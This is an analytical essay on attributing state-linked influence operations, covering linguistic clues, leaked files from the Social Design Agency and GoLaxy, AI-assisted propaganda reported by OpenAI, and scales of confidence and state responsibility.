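The accounts in one of the groups had posted an identical tweet urging American lawmakers to press for de-escalation. It linked to a campaign by the Friends Committee on National Legislation, a Quaker lobbying organisation that promoted it openly on its own website and Twitter account, so anyone could identify the campaign's source without an algorithm. However, the accounts wrote almost nothing else and retweeted heavily, and Elmas and colleagues suspect that somebody may have used a network of retweet bots.

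The largest group mainly amplified two accounts associated with Iran's supreme leader. Elmas and colleagues say they would need more evidence to call the group state-sponsored, since admirers might retweet the same accounts.

Coordination and deception are separate properties. A trade union's supporters may coordinate without deceiving anyone, while one person acting alone can deceive with a single fake account. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) reports that researchers have had good results in detecting coordination but only limited success in telling authentic coordination from inauthentic. To tell them apart, an analyst has to examine the accounts themselves, for instance by checking whether their owners exist and are where they claim to be.

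### What language gives away

Mistakes in a text can contradict a false identity. In August 2026, OpenAI published an example from the website of the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank, where an article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call their alliance of social democrats, liberals and greens the *Ampelkoalition*, or traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. An English or German speaker would be very unlikely to use the word, so OpenAI concluded that the passage was probably machine-translated from a Slavic language.

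The phrase is good evidence because it has few other explanations, whereas clumsy writing in general has many. "American Observer", a Telegram channel connected to the same operators, promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". An American editor is unlikely to have written that, but the mistake doesn't point to any particular language.

Even the Svetofor phrase doesn't show who employed the writer. Israel has a large Russian-speaking population, so a genuine Israeli institute could publish a bad translation from Russian. The author may also have had no connection with the operators, since most of the articles that OpenAI sampled were copied and the site's articles hadn't come from ChatGPT.

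Script can provide a similar clue. The people behind Nimbus Hub wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, which is standard in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong normally uses Traditional characters. OpenAI took this as a sign that they were on the mainland. Unlike their working hours, the script conflicts with their cover story. But script reflects where a person learned to write, and many people in Hong Kong grew up on the mainland. The clue makes a mainland operator more likely but is not enough to identify a particular company or ministry.

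In "Trolling Stone", language would have been a poor guide to the client. Most users wrote their prompts in Russian, a user in Pakistan linked to a contractor wrote in English, and the output was in Argentine Spanish. The content was mostly about one man's court case, and OpenAI named no client, but someone who saw only the Russian prompts and the fake accounts might have suspected the Kremlin.

### How language models change the evidence

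Operators used to need a native speaker to avoid language mistakes, but a language model now does much of that work. The "Trolling Stone" users had ChatGPT translate articles from Russian into Argentine Spanish, and the operators who promoted the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian.

As a result, fluent writing has lost most of its value as evidence that the writer is a local. Suppose, for illustration, that 90 percent of native speakers and 20 percent of foreign operators once wrote without obvious errors. A clean text would then have had a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of a native speaker. If models raise the foreign operators' share to 85 percent, the ratio falls to about 1.06. Specific mistakes like "Svetofor" are still informative, but analysts should expect to find fewer of them, mostly from careless operators.

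The same tools produce new clues, most of which only the AI company can see. A prompt may be in the operator's own language even when the published post is in perfect English. One of the Burke operators repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of the Telegram channels' posts, including those of the supposedly American channel. The "No Bell" user, who wrote articles about African politics, mostly prompted in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions and attributed them to a manager. Those instructions are better evidence of an employer than any grammatical slip, although they don't identify the manager's organisation.

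Some traces reach the public. The "No Bell" user sometimes asked ChatGPT to avoid em dashes, which many readers associate with AI. A Ghanaian news site published one of the articles with the dashes stripped out, which left a sentence garbled. Readers could see only the error, but OpenAI could compare the sentence with the version its model had generated. That comparison links the article to a ChatGPT account, but the missing dash doesn't indicate the writer's nationality.

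### Who benefits, and who wants to be blamed

When analysts have little other evidence, they often rely on whether a message matches a government's position and who benefits from it. These are the weakest grounds for attribution, because sincere supporters and other states can have the same aims.

Smith and colleagues' corruption case shows how the reasoning can become circular. The underlying study collected more than 130,000 messages about corruption in Ukraine and identified 86 incidents as pro-Kremlin, partly because their narratives agreed with the Kremlin's line. The final assessment then listed the narratives' agreement with Russian state messaging as evidence of Russian involvement. Because the incidents were selected partly for this agreement, it can't also count as a finding about them. The channels' histories are better evidence, since 462 of the sources had direct Russian affiliations.

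A narrative test is even less useful when almost any message would pass it. Smith and colleagues describe Russian propaganda as a "firehose" that gives different audiences contradictory stories. If both a claim and its opposite can count as Kremlin-aligned, alignment does little to identify the source. Operators may also have no settled position. Elmas and colleagues cite a network of more than 25 accounts, many of them claiming to be in India, that switched between pro-Israeli and pro-Palestinian disinformation in the first days of the war. An analyst who inferred the sponsor from the message would have reached different conclusions depending on the day.

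Attribution based on who appears to benefit can be wrong. A "No Bell" article argued that Angola's president deserved the Nobel Peace Prize. The user had told ChatGPT that the purpose was to antagonise Donald Trump's team, but anyone who asked who benefits would have looked to Angola.

That user wasn't trying to frame Angola, but an operator could easily do so deliberately. Analysts call this a false flag, and it can be done with behaviour and language as well as with website code. Slogans, posting hours and stray foreign words in an English text are all easy to fake. A language model can add traces of Russian to a text as well as remove them. A long, consistent history is much harder to forge, as it is with shared analytics codes.

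Not every clue is suspect. Somebody who wanted to frame Russia would probably choose something more visible than an obscure German political nickname, and the Burke operators were trying to hide their Russian origins. But a sufficiently patient forger would choose an obscure clue because it seems an unlikely choice. The record of exposed cases can't show how often false flags succeed, because a successful one is listed under the wrong culprit. The best protection is evidence that the forger couldn't have planted or didn't expect anyone to see, such as an operation's internal files.

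## Leaked documents, court filings and operators' own records

A fake newspaper can look the same from the outside whether a volunteer, a contractor or a ministry runs it. Internal records can show which of them does, because people who run an operation for a client have to write minutes, task assignments, invoices and reports on results for each other. Orders, budgets and clients' names appear in these records, but almost never in the posts or on the servers.

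Such records can still mislead. A file may be a forgery, or it may be genuine but contain false claims that its author made to impress a client. Authentication can detect only forgery, so it does not show whether a genuine invoice charges for work that nobody did.

### Checking that a file is genuine

Investigators first establish a file's chain of custody, meaning who has held it, how they got it and whether anyone could have altered it. A company that hands over its records under a court order can vouch for them, but an anonymous hacker can't. The hacker could have slipped one forged memo in among thousands of real ones, so confirming part of an archive doesn't confirm the rest.

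Metadata, the details software saves with a file, can show when somebody created it and under what user name. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal ‘Cognitive Strikes’ on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) used metadata to date a plan from Russia's Social Design Agency (SDA), the contractor behind Doppelganger, to May 2023. Anyone can fake a creation date by resetting a computer's clock, so metadata is better for exposing careless forgeries than for proving that a file is real.

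A file is usually more convincing when it matches something that happened and that a forger couldn't have known about. In September 2025, a group of men left pigs' heads outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. A Serbian court later convicted three of them and found that Russian intelligence had directed them. The files that Laine and colleagues obtained include a report on the operation, with photographs of the heads taken before the men put them out. Nobody had published those photographs, so a forger working from news coverage wouldn't have had them. By 2026 a forger could have generated them with AI, which is a reason to compare the details with police evidence.

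A leaked file's match with a later event is convincing only if someone can show that the file existed before the event. In one leaked chat, a Russian official says that a retired French general is ready to state that peace will come on Moscow's terms. A timestamp puts the message before 23 January 2025, and TASS published an interview with the general along those lines in April. But reporters didn't publish the chat until May 2026. Without proof of an earlier copy, someone could have forged the message after the interview and backdated it.

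Employees' statements can also help show that leaked documents are genuine. After files from a Chinese hacking contractor appeared online, two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, according to The Record's *Leaked documents open the lid on China's commercial hacking industry*. A company has little reason to investigate the leak of documents it never wrote. A leak is also harder to forge when it contains many kinds of documents. IStories' *The Central African Republic Supports Trump* (2026) draws on more than 1,400 pages about Russian operations in Africa and Latin America, including staff lists, invoices and airline tickets. A forger would have had to make these consistent with each other and with the airlines' own records.

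### The Doppelganger affidavit

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024) is one of the most detailed public accounts of who ordered an influence operation. An FBI agent swore it that September so that the government could seize 32 internet domains. The agent had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires, and no defence lawyer had a chance to challenge the evidence first.

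The evidence about the sponsor comes largely from notes that Ilya Gambashidze, the head of SDA, took at meetings with Russia's Presidential Administration. The notes cover at least 20 meetings between April 2022 and April 2023. At one in July 2022, the participants decided to focus on Germany and discussed changing "Russian" to "Recent" in the name of the news site RRN. In January 2023, Gambashidze wrote that they had "reported to the President about the project".

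Gambashidze often used initials, so the agent had to infer who some participants were. "SVK", who gives instructions and approves ideas in the notes, fits Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. "SAZ", who appears in at least 13 notes, is probably Sofia Zakharova, another official there. Both inferences are reasonable, though the notes don't explicitly identify either person.

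Invoices connect SDA to the fake websites. It had at least 27 for translation, which listed files by name. One from December 2023 lists "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and the agent found an article with almost the same headline on a counterfeit Washington Post site. All six file names on that invoice matched articles on fake Washington Post or Fox News pages. A rival agency falsely claiming credit for a famous campaign would be unlikely to have a translator's bill for the individual articles.

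The FBI could also demand records that outside researchers never see. The person who registered RRN's domain gave a Moscow address, and the phone number on the site's Gmail account matched the one on her American visa applications. Google's records linked an SDA employee's email account to the account of another Doppelganger brand through cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser. Shared cookies normally mean someone opened both accounts on the same device.

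OpenAI's records showed that people linked to Doppelganger had bought accounts to generate and edit articles and comments for its websites. The accounts involved five email addresses, one of which shared cookies with RRN's Gmail account. These records are much better evidence of AI use than a suspicious writing style because they connect a paying customer to a particular website. Meta's records also indicated that advertisements attacking American politicians used AI-generated images and videos, but the agent called that use only "apparent".

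The payment records were less conclusive. Many of the fake newspaper domains had been rented under four invented names, and the FBI traced cryptocurrency payments made under several of these names to an account at an exchange. The account's owner, a man with Russian identity documents, told investigators that he moved money for strangers and didn't know where it came from. The FBI agent also treated the operators' three layers of rented servers as typical of state-backed work. That is weak evidence, since ordinary criminals hide their locations too. In addition, the user of one of the invented names had opened a page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, with a script for setting up such layers.

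### The leaked files and the agency's boasts

The German outlets Süddeutsche Zeitung, NDR and WDR also obtained SDA files, from an anonymous source who said the agency had been hacked, according to an RFE/RL report republished by FinChannel. Some of the same records appear in the American court filing. The affidavit describes its SDA documents as "lawfully obtained" and dates their acquisition to before June 2024, but doesn't explain how the FBI got them. If both sets came from a single hack, their agreement would show that nobody had altered one copy afterwards, but it wouldn't independently prove that the originals were real.

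The 2026 leak supports the earlier files. It contains workplace chat screenshots from the account of "Kristin Kiler", whom a staff list identifies as Sofia Zakharova. In one conversation she is waiting for approval from "SVK". In another she asks why Gambashidze took notes at all the closed meetings. gnidaproject's *Recent Social Design Agency leak points to Storm-1516 coordination* gives her full list of questions, including how a foreign intelligence agency had extracted "all of the company’s classified information". If the chat is genuine, Zakharova, the official who oversaw the project, treated both the notes and the breach as real. But a forger could have taken the idea from the published affidavit, so the chat's value depends on separate evidence that the 2026 files are genuine.

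Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, argued in the Foreign Affairs article *The Lies Russia Tells Itself* that the agency exaggerated its success to its funders. An exhibit in the affidavit shows how it could have done this. SDA compiled 15 publications about Doppelganger, by Meta, the French government, newspapers and others, and told its readers that Western countries were "seriously concerned by the effectiveness of the project". The publications had exposed the campaign, but SDA presented this as an achievement. In an interview with Lawfare, Rid described a feedback loop in which a threat becomes significant because people believe it is huge.

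The argument is persuasive because SDA needed its client to keep paying, and the client couldn't easily check whether German voters had changed their minds. The same motive casts doubt on some of SDA's other claims. Its records credit the agency with a meme mocking President Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X and other users reshared 86,000 times. SDA could have taken credit for someone else's meme, so a draft from before it spread would be far better evidence that the agency made it.

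However, exaggerated claims of success don't weaken the evidence about the sponsor, because Rid's explanation assumes that the agency had a paymaster to impress. Some of the leaked numbers are also harder to inflate than the agency's own totals because they come from Meta. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) combined 480 screenshots from Facebook's advertising dashboard with more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had already detected. It estimated that SDA's advertisements had drawn over 123,000 clicks in the EU after the EU sanctioned the agency in July 2023, and had earned Meta at least $338,000. The click counts don't show what readers thought of the articles.

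### The GoLaxy papers

GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute under the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, openly sells public opinion analysis. In August 2025, Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University described a set of its internal documents in a New York Times essay. Axios then said in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* that it couldn't independently verify the documents and that GoLaxy had denied the claims. The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released nearly 400 pages of the documents in September.

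The documents describe the "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro, which is supposed to run an influence campaign from start to finish. It follows political news and the views of prominent accounts, then picks people to target. The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) reports, for example, that GoLaxy claimed to have filtered 180,000 Hong Kong Twitter users down to about 3,000 key figures. The system then uses language models, including DeepSeek's reasoning model, to give invented people their own voices and adapt their messages to each audience. GoLaxy also kept profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders.

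These documents were apparently a pitch to senior leaders of the Academy of Sciences, so GoLaxy had the same reason to boast as SDA did. Thomson, in The Register, quotes GoLaxy's claim that the system "already possesses the ability" to target people in real time and "perform rapid counterattacks", but software companies often use the present tense for features that barely work. Benson himself told The Record that he was "very skeptical" at first.

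GoLaxy allegedly used its personas before Taiwan's election in January 2024 and to counter opposition to Hong Kong's national security law of 2020. DeepSeek didn't release its open reasoning model until January 2025, so GoLaxy couldn't have used it in those campaigns. The older campaigns may not have had the abilities described in the newer sales material.

Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, describe GoLaxy as already deploying AI-driven propaganda at scale. In *Cheap Tricks*, a report for the network analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) accept that the leaked documents show an ambition to build sophisticated, large-scale AI operations, but write that they had "not yet observed compelling evidence of a campaign of this nature". The operations they examined mostly used AI for cheap, low-quality content, and many made obvious mistakes.

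Graphika did not find such a campaign, but this is only moderate evidence that none existed. GoLaxy advertised personas that avoid detection, and a system that did this well would leave investigators little to find. The lack of traces doesn't support GoLaxy's claims either, since a system that didn't work would leave none. A list of persona accounts in the company's files that matched real accounts on X or Facebook would be much more informative.

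The evidence for data collection is stronger. The Taipei Times (2026) reports that documents collected by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, describe a database that records the careers, homes, education and religion of Taiwanese politicians, including President William Lai. Such a database could support a campaign, but a firm that only monitors opinion might build one too. The client's identity is also uncertain. GoLaxy says it isn't affiliated with any government agency, and Defense One (2025) found no public confirmation of direct government control. However, the researchers said the documents indicate that GoLaxy has worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies.

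### "Cyber special operations"

Status reports on China's "cyber special operations" became public because a user pasted them into ChatGPT and asked it to polish them. In February 2026, OpenAI described the user's account, which was linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. The chain of custody is unusually good, since OpenAI received the text directly from the user and knows when. The reports may still be inaccurate, because an official may exaggerate to a superior just as a contractor may to a client.

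The user claimed that 300 operators worked on influence operations in one province and mentioned similar teams in others. The operations supposedly used thousands of accounts on Chinese platforms and more than 300 foreign ones. Teams in the province had reportedly experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, language models from China that they ran on their own machines, and with YOLOv8, an image recognition model. OpenAI couldn't confirm this because locally run models leave no logs with their developers.

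One campaign could be checked in some detail. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan had six parts, including criticism of her stance on immigration, accusations of far-right sympathies and anger about American tariffs. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user returned with a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The report covered five of the six topics and listed a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont", which the operators claimed to have launched.

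OpenAI's investigators searched for the hashtag and found it in posts on X, the art site Pixiv and the blogging service Blogspot, starting in late October. As the plan had proposed, the posts accused Takaichi of far-right links and complained about tariffs. Many of the accounts were new. In November, a more natural Japanese version of the hashtag appeared with the same memes. One YouTube channel used both versions for the same video, which suggests that the operators had corrected their own hashtag.

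This is a strong match because the phrase was rare and slightly odd, and OpenAI had a copy of the plan from before the posts appeared. The user might have taken credit for someone else's hashtag, but few people outside the operation would have seen it. By late November, none of the YouTube videos had more than four views, the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108, and the posts on X typically had no likes or replies. The audience may have been somewhat larger, because the user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

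Other claims matched public traces less exactly. The user described a website called the "pro-Japan exhibition hall" that exposed dissidents' personal information, and a site OpenAI had linked to Spamouflage in 2024 used that name as its logo. The user also described spreading a false report that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. Voice of America had covered such a rumour in 2023, which included fake obituaries and gravestones. Anyone could have read that article, so this match is weaker evidence than the one with the obscure hashtag.

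OpenAI couldn't verify the staffing numbers or most of the activity that took place out of public view. For example, the user claimed that operators had posed as American immigration officials to intimidate a dissident and had sent a platform forged documents from a US court. The user also claimed that thousands of false complaints had led X to restrict the account of a critic, Hui Bo. The account was restricted when OpenAI checked, but only X could establish whether the complaints were the reason.

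### Intent, capability, deployment and effect

A document can be evidence of intent (what somebody wanted to do), capability (what they had the staff, money and tools to do), deployment (what they actually did) or effect (what changed as a result).

| Record | Intent | Capability | Deployment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from the Kremlin meetings | Strong, including the sponsor's | Some | Some, where the notes name real websites | None |
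| SDA's project proposals | Strong | Claimed | None on their own | None |
| SDA's invoices, with company records | Some | Strong | Strong | None beyond clicks on advertisements |
| GoLaxy papers | Strong for the seller, weaker for the state | Claimed, with better evidence for data collection | Alleged in Hong Kong and Taiwan | None |
| "Cyber special operations" reports | Strong | Claimed; staffing unverified | Strong for the Takaichi campaign, mixed for the rest | Very low for the Takaichi posts; unverified for harassment |

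Evidence that an operation was planned doesn't establish that it was carried out. SDA drew up a plan for 200 Twitter accounts, four in every American state, that would reach a million followers within a year. The proposal shows what the agency wanted to sell, but not that the client approved it or that anyone opened the accounts. GoLaxy's pitch has the same limit, and a signed contract would be better evidence of what the Chinese state wanted.

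Reports written after an operation are better evidence of deployment, but the people who write them still choose what to count. One file in the 2026 leak claims over 86 million views for a false story that Zelensky had bought his mother a flat in Dubai's Burj Khalifa. According to gnidaproject, which attributes the report to the Storm-1516 team, such reports count views from 17 to 19 "counterparties" that spread the stories for the operation. Even a simple count can be wrong. In the translation of the pigs' heads report published by the exiled Russian businessman Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the team claims to have reached ten sites, one more than reporters counted.

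An admission of failure deserves more trust, because the author gains little by inventing it. The Chinese user recorded that one unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts (under 0.3 percent) had received more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the operation's own accounts.

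## Confidence levels and degrees of state responsibility

An attribution often ends with a sentence such as "we assess with high confidence that the operation was state-coordinated". "High confidence" belongs to a scale of certainty and "state-coordinated" to a scale of state responsibility. Organisations vary in how they define both scales, so they can give the same evidence quite different labels.

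### Likelihood and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that a claim is true. Confidence describes the quality of the evidence and reasoning behind that probability. An ordinary coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is high. If someone has filed the coin down, 50 percent may still be the best estimate, but confidence in it is low because a few test tosses could change the estimate a lot.

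*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), bars American intelligence analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. It gives percentages for words of likelihood, such as 55 to 80 percent for "likely" and 80 to 95 percent for "very likely". It gives none for confidence levels, which depend on factors such as the quantity and quality of the sources.

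The rule followed complaints from senior officials who couldn't understand what they were being told. *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2013) describes the debate in spring 2011 over whether Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan. Estimates of the probability ranged from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent, and the president found the discussion confusing.

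Stating likelihood and confidence in separate sentences didn't end the confusion between them, according to a 2019 paper released by the US National Intelligence University (2024). Much the same factors determine both, so they can't vary independently. "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow" makes sense with moderate confidence, but the paper calls it nonsensical to say that Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and then claim low confidence, because near certainty requires good evidence. The paper also notes that most intelligence products seem to default to "moderate" confidence, which tells readers very little.

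### Two meanings of "high confidence"

Microsoft's 2023 model follows American usage and has three levels, with no numbers. High confidence generally means the information is of high quality, or the question allows a solid judgment, though the judgment may still be wrong. Moderate confidence means the information is credible and plausible but not of high enough quality, or not corroborated enough, for a higher level. Low confidence means the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated.

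Smith and colleagues include a table of confidence levels that runs from 0 to 100. Low confidence is 20 to 39, moderate is 40 to 59, high is 60 to 79 and very high is 80 to 100. The row for high confidence also contains the words "likely" and "probable", so the table is in effect a scale of likelihood. That row covers a score of 70, which a widely used format for exchanging threat data labels "medium". The table also assigns its five levels to Microsoft's model, which has only three.

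Suppose an anonymous source leaks a memo in which a marketing agency discusses running a network of fake accounts. Analysts can't corroborate the memo, but they know the agency has done similar work before and estimate a 70 percent probability that it ran the network. That is high confidence on the numeric table but moderate at best under Microsoft's definitions, because one uncorroborated memo from an unknown source is thin evidence, however plausible. If the analysts publish "high confidence" without a definition, a reader used to Microsoft's model will assume they have solid, corroborated information, while a reader using the table will expect between two and four of every ten such attributions to be wrong.

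Defining every grade helps, and Smith and colleagues argue that it matters more than the choice of scale. But a scale that grades the evidence isn't interchangeable with one that grades the claim, even if both define every grade.

Smith and colleagues add to the confusion by calling the grades on their scale "confidence intervals", and Microsoft also uses the term loosely. In statistics, a confidence interval is a range calculated from a sample. If a pollster puts a party's support at 49 to 55 percent with 95 percent confidence, the method behind that range would capture the true figure in about 95 of 100 repeated polls. An analyst picks a grade on Smith's scale by judgment, with no sample or formula, so the band from 60 to 79 isn't a margin of error.

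A single confidence grade can also hide differences within one network. Smith and colleagues advise analysts to report a range, since they may be almost sure that a government runs its official account but much less sure that it runs the anonymous accounts that repeat that account's posts.

### The spectrum of state responsibility

The second scale comes from cybersecurity. In *Beyond Attribution*, Healey (2012) argued that policymakers often care less about who carried out a cyberattack than about which government is to blame. He proposed a ten-step spectrum of state responsibility, which Smith and colleagues adapt to influence operations.

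The two lowest steps cover governments that try to stop attacks from their territory, with or without success. They fit influence operations poorly. A government can ban hacking without much controversy, but a ban on misleading political speech would also catch its own citizens. Smith and colleagues point to laws against false information in Belarus and China, and to criticism that governments use such laws against opponents. The remaining eight steps are more useful:

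| Degree | The government's role | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| State-ignored | Knows about the operation and chooses not to act | Signs that it knew and took no official action |
| State-encouraged | Encourages outsiders who run the operation themselves | Officials endorse or repeat its stories, which fit the government's aims |
| State-shaped | Gives outsiders some support, such as informal coordination | Correspondence, shared events or shared board seats; stories that change when the official line changes |
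| State-coordinated | Coordinates outsiders and helps them, often secretly | Shared information, procurement contracts or technical support |
| State-ordered | Uses outsiders to carry out the operation on its behalf | Proof of direct command, with substantial money or technical help |
| State-rogue-conducted | Officials run the operation without approval | Proof that officials took part and that the government hadn't sanctioned it |
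| State-executed and state-integrated | Controls the operation directly, with its own staff and resources | Proof of that control and of the staff and resources |

The evidence for the lower steps is easy to collect but also easy to explain in other ways. An official may repeat a story that he saw online and liked. A volunteer who watches state television will change her posts when the official line changes, even if she has never spoken to an official. From "state-coordinated" upwards, an analyst usually needs private records. The Kremlin meeting notes in the Doppelganger affidavit, if accurate, support "state-ordered", which posts and timestamps alone could hardly do.

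Alleging a higher degree of state responsibility is a stronger accusation, and it needs its own confidence level. An analyst may be nearly certain that a government encouraged an operation and still think it unlikely that the government ordered it.

### The corruption case

Smith and colleagues apply both scales to the Telegram campaign about Ukrainian corruption. They rate the technical evidence moderate to high and the behavioural and contextual evidence high. They conclude with high confidence that Russia's role was "state-shaped to state-coordinated".

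Smith and colleagues use their labels inconsistently. They equate "high" here with a likelihood of at least 80 percent, which is "very high" in their table. In their conclusions they place the campaign between "state-shaped" and "state-directed", but "state-directed" isn't a step on the spectrum, and a reader could easily take it to mean that the Kremlin gave orders.

A range of steps on the scale of state responsibility also hides how likely each step is. If there is a 70 percent chance that Russia only shaped the campaign and a 12 percent chance that it went further and coordinated it, the range as a whole has a probability of 82 percent. A headline that called the disinformation "state-coordinated" would then present a claim with a 12 percent probability as if its probability were 82 percent.

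The evidence of state support has three parts: state-aligned media amplified the stories, the stories shifted along with official rhetoric, and somebody supplied bots and infrastructure. The first two are evidence of the lower degrees of state responsibility. Bots cost money, but private customers can buy them too. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they have no payment records, contracts or internal orders, the kinds of evidence that would establish coordination.

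They consider some alternatives, accepting that the evidence doesn't prove direct command and arguing that the campaign fits Russia's interests too openly to be the work of rogue officials. But they don't discuss the most obvious alternative, "state-encouraged", which is the step just below their range. Sympathetic bloggers and commercial channels might have run much of the campaign while state media encouraged them. Under ODNI's standards, analysts should assess plausible alternatives like this one.

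Most of the data come from Centre for Strategic Communications and Information Security's *How Russian Propaganda Speculates on the Topic of Corruption in Ukraine* (2024), a study by the Ukrainian body that later co-published the 2026 report. The centre worked with Osavul, a company that sells monitoring software. The later account is stronger than the original in three places:

- Smith and colleagues link reposting within one to three minutes to a group of 50 incidents. The original gives that interval for a single network of channels, supposedly from Zaporizhzhia and Dnipro.
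- They write that 19 comments by 11 accounts matched templates from the Digital Army of Russia channel. The original describes the comments and the channel separately and doesn't report a match. Smith and colleagues link to two of the channel's tasks but don't set the comments beside them. The matching text was the best evidence of shared instructions, so this gap is serious.
- They describe a spike in messages after President Zelensky's visit to the United States in December 2023. The original mentions one incident after a visit, with 68 messages. To establish a spike, one would also have to allow for ordinary news coverage, which rises after any presidential trip.

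It isn't clear that this was one operation. An "incident" in the study is a group of at least six messages on one theme. The analysts recorded coordinated posting in 50 of the 86 incidents, and the other 36 may have had no common organiser. The seven narratives that the centre extracted account for about 3,950 of the 130,000 messages it collected, or roughly 3 percent.

Some of the material was also true, or at least sincere. One of the centre's examples is the circulation of a poll in which about 80 percent of Ukrainians held Zelensky responsible for corruption. Another Ukrainian body, the National Agency on Corruption Prevention, wrote in *More than 40% of posts about corruption and anti-corruption are disinformation* (2024) that the discussion "largely reflects the acute real problem". The narrative test could flag even mainstream outlets. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN summarised a BBC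 article as saying that reconstruction had run into high levels of corruption, whereas the BBC had reported donors' concerns about accounting for the money. The centre took this as clear Russian influence, but it could also have been a hurried editor's mistake.

Smith and colleagues base their rating on the agreement of "multiple, independent evidence classes", but the classes overlap. Near-simultaneous posting counts twice, as technical and as behavioural evidence, and most of the other evidence comes from the same study. Counting one finding as two inflates the probability, just as counting several traits of one hosting package separately does.

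The published evidence supports high confidence that some channels coordinated and that Russian state media promoted the same stories. It gives moderate support to "state-shaped" for the channels with known Russian ties, but doesn't establish "state-coordinated". Russia may well have coordinated the campaign, since leaked records show its officials directing similar ones, but this only raises the prior probability, before considering evidence about these particular channels. The Centre for Strategic Communication's *Russians Spread New PSYOP Discrediting Ukraine for "Total" Corruption* reports that propagandists received new instructions from Moscow to attack Ukraine over corruption. An authenticated copy of such instructions would be much stronger evidence of state coordination than more matching posts.

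### Inherited attribution

Few organisations can investigate an entire operation, so most base part of their attribution on someone else's findings. Smith and colleagues call this an inherited attribution and advise analysts to ask how trustworthy the original source is.

Their own case is an example of this borrowing. The Centre for Strategic Communications and Information Security used lists from Ukraine's military intelligence and security services, along with data from other organisations, to decide which supposedly Ukrainian channels were really Russian. Its project partner announced the results in April 2024 in NACP's *Corruption is in the focus of Kremlin's information operations against Ukraine* (2024). Euromaidan Press' *Debunked* (2024) repeated the figures a few weeks later. Smith and colleagues used them again in 2026, and Small Wars Journal reprinted text from the summary of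 their report.

The anti-corruption agency would have announced the figures whether or not the intelligence lists were accurate, so its announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and adds practically no evidence. Someone who came across all five publications could therefore overestimate the evidence by concluding that five organisations agreed. A laboratory that traced the channels' owners with its own data would add a good deal of evidence, even if it reached the same answer.

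Claims can also become stronger when repeated. The centre first writes that some channels in a group that includes Ukraine.ru are "affiliated with Russian special services". A few pages later, it lists Ukraine.ru among several channels that are all "controlled" by those services. Affiliation could mean a shared contact or an occasional payment, while control belongs near the top of the spectrum of state responsibility.

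Such chains often start with platform announcements. Hybrid CoE's *Attribution of information influence operations is broken* counts more than 350 takedowns that Google, Facebook and Twitter had announced since 2018. The companies usually named a culprit but rarely shared the evidence, so researchers who build on these announcements can't check them.

Grouping incidents has a similar effect. EU DisinfoLab (2026) treats Doppelganger, the RRN media brands and a third cluster called Undercut as separate sets of activity, all operated by the Social Design Agency. An analyst who assigns a new article to one of these sets therefore also attributes it to the agency. If the article is only a copy that an unconnected website reposted, the analyst wrongly attributes that copy to the agency and its client.

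Inherited findings can still be useful, since Ukrainian intelligence may have intercepts that settle who runs a channel. An outside analyst who can't see those intercepts should name the lists as the source and express no more confidence in a channel's ownership than the lists justify.

### What courts and regulators ask for

Smith and colleagues expect organisations linked to Russia's influence apparatus to challenge sanctions and account removals in court. They argue that EU sanctions and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, are raising the standard of evidence. The sanctions and the Act require proof of different claims.

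EU sanctions name people or organisations and state the reasons, and the targets can challenge them in the EU's courts. The judges look for a sufficiently solid factual basis, which is less than proof beyond reasonable doubt. In July 2022 the EU's General Court upheld the broadcasting ban on RT France. The channel's programmes and its Russian state funding were public, so nobody had to prove who operated it. Sanctions on a covert contractor are harder to defend, because the EU also has to link the company to the accounts or websites involved. Invoices and registration records can help establish that link, but content that matches Kremlin narratives would be a weak basis for freezing assets.

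The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automated manipulation. A platform can meet that duty without identifying a state. When it removes an account, it normally has to give the user its reasons, including the facts it relied on, and the user can challenge the decision. Evidence that the account was fake or part of a coordinated network may be enough to justify the removal. If the platform also blames Russia, it may have to defend that claim too.

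International law sets a much higher bar for state responsibility. In a statement collected by CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn, Canada says that states are responsible for unlawful cyber acts by outsiders who follow their instructions or act under their direction or control. "State-ordered" fits that description, "state-encouraged" and "state-shaped" do not, and "state-coordinated" would depend on the details. So even if Smith and colleagues' rating is right, it may not make Russia legally responsible for the corruption campaign. The campaign would also have to break international law, and Smith and colleagues describe foreign information manipulation as mostly legal.

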